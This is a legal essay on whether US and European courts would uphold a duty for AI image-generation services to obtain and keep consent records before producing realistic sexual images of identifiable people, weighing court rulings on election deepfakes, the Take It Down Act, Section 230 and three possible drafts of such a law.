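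The government's interest in labeling all synthetic media is weaker than its interest in keeping minors out of pornography. Viewers may like to know that a model made a landscape, but few are harmed if they don't. The interest is stronger when a fake shows a candidate confessing to a crime, but the litigation over California's election laws suggests that judges would be skeptical even then.

Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan," makes political parodies, including a 2024 video that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. California's AB 2839 let anyone who received materially deceptive election content sue over it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he struck the law down because it was not the least restrictive way to protect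 them. He also found it unconstitutionally vague.

Several of his reasons would apply to a careless record-keeping law:

- AB 2839 punished fakes likely to harm a candidate and ignored fakes that flattered one, so it favored one viewpoint.
- It treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than people like Kohls.
- It covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whereas defamation and fraud have stricter requirements.
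- Parodies needed a disclaimer. When Mendez first blocked the law in 2024, he found that the required text would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

A consent duty avoids most of these problems. It would apply equally to flattering and cruel nudes, and keeping the record in hidden data or a private file would not spoil a joke. Counterspeech, the remedy judges usually prefer in politics, is also much less useful to the person in a fake nude. A candidate can deny having said something and voters may believe it, but someone who announces that a nude of her is fake draws more attention to it.

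The duty would still need a limit for honest mistakes. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out a bookseller's conviction because the law allowed it even if he did not know the book was obscene. The justices feared that shops would stock only books their owners had inspected. If operators of a generation service faced prison whenever their software misclassified a picture, they would have a similar reason to block swimwear and medical drawings.

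### Would removing images afterwards be enough?

A challenger would first name the federal Take It Down Act as a less restrictive law. Its rules for platforms have applied since May 19, 2026. A depicted person sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that she did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. A person who knowingly publishes such an image can go to prison for up to two years if it shows an adult, or three if it shows a minor.

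The challenger would argue that these rules burden only images that someone has complained about, while a record-keeping duty burdens every lawful image as well. The same argument won in 2020, though that case concerned age rather than consent.

The best reply is that removal comes after the harm. Suppose a boy uses an AI service to make a fake nude of a classmate on Friday evening and posts it where the whole school can see it. A service that had to ask her first would not have made the image. Under the removal rules, if she finds out and reports it on Monday morning, the platform has until Wednesday morning to remove it. By then it has been online for four and a half days, and other students may have saved copies. The removal rules also do not cover email, and they cannot help with an image that the boy keeps and threatens to publish, although the act makes it a crime to use such a threat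 to coerce or distress her.

This reply supports the duty to obtain consent more than the duty to record it. A challenger could propose a law that forbids services to make such images without consent but lets them decide how to prove consent. The state would then have to explain what a stored record adds. It could say that without one, a service can claim the person depicted agreed, and a judge has only that person's word against the company's. That is reasonable, but the state would need evidence that such disputes happen, since the Third Circuit was unwilling to accept records that protect nobody.

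Opponents might also find the Take It Down Act an awkward example. Free-speech groups have warned that it invites false complaints, since platforms have little time to check requests and little reason to refuse them. A consent record could help a platform reject a false complaint about a licensed image, if the service could share the record.

### Section 230 and federal override

Courts strike down some state laws without reaching the free speech question. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. Elon Musk's X Corp. was among the challengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge Mendez held that section 230 overrides the law.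 A state law requiring social networks to keep consent records for their users' images would risk the same result.

Section 230 is a weaker defense for a service that generates content. During a 2023 argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect poetry written by AI. A service might answer that the customer supplied the photograph and the idea, but the sexual image did not exist until the service's model made it. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so Congress could avoid the dispute by making the duty part of that law, as it did for pornography.

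The federal government could also deliberately override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, including any that force AI companies to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and this one excluded child-safety rules from the override that the administration would propose to Congress. That exception might not cover a consent law that also protects adults.

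### Three ways to write the duty

The scope of the duty affects both the test a court applies and the result. For example, a service might make ten million images a day, of which 500,000 are sexual and 10,000 are realistic sexual images of identifiable people.

| The law requires records for | Records a day | Share that are realistic sexual images of real people | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated images | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | Intermediate, if the record is the same for every image |
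| All sexual images | 500,000 | 2% | Strict |
| Realistic sexual images of identifiable people | 10,000 | 100% | Probably strict |

The broadest draft, which covers all generated images, might face the mildest test because it applies regardless of what the images show. A requirement to keep a short automatic log of the model and the time of generation could survive. A requirement to obtain consent or the customer's legal name probably would not, since it would burden millions of harmless images and the Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech. The draft also does the least for victims because it doesn't address consent.

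A draft covering all sexual images copies the words that made section 2257 content-based and extends them to invented people, whom section 2257 leaves out. Under *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the First Amendment protects most images of invented people, and they depict no real person who needs protection. The state could argue that it needs the records to tell real people from invented ones, but Justice Kennedy's opinion in that case rejected a similar argument for a ban. A court would be more lenient toward a record-keeping rule than a ban, but it would still be likely to find 490,000 unnecessary records a day too many.

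The draft covering realistic sexual images of identifiable people has the best chance. It would still single out a subject, so the state should expect strict scrutiny and try to satisfy it. Every record would concern somebody who could be harmed. The word "realistic" matters because in 1988 the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, partly on the ground that nobody could have taken it as fact. The draft would also need an exception for news reporting and other matters of public concern.

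Even this draft could be broad in practice. With the error rates in the earlier example, a service's software would flag about 109,400 images a day, and more than nine in ten would need no consent record. A challenger would emphasize that figure. The law could reduce the problem by applying only when a customer uploads a photograph of a person, or names one, and asks for a sexual image. It would miss some deepfakes, but far fewer lawful customers would have to prove anything.

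### How a European court would frame it

A court applying the European Convention on Human Rights would ask whether the law is clear, pursues a legitimate aim and restricts expression no more than necessary, rather than choosing a level of scrutiny as an American court does. It would also weigh the depicted person's right to private life, which governments sometimes have a duty to protect. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden because its law gave no remedy to a 14-year-old girl whose stepfather had tried to film her naked. An American court has no equivalent government duty to weigh in the depicted person's favor.

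The record itself would probably be more controversial. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store data about everyone's communications for six months to two years, because it covered people with no link to any crime. A log of every generated image would raise a similar objection. EU data protection law also gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, so a service would need a good reason to keep a record that a named woman had approved an explicit scene, and would have to delete it once that reason no longer applied.
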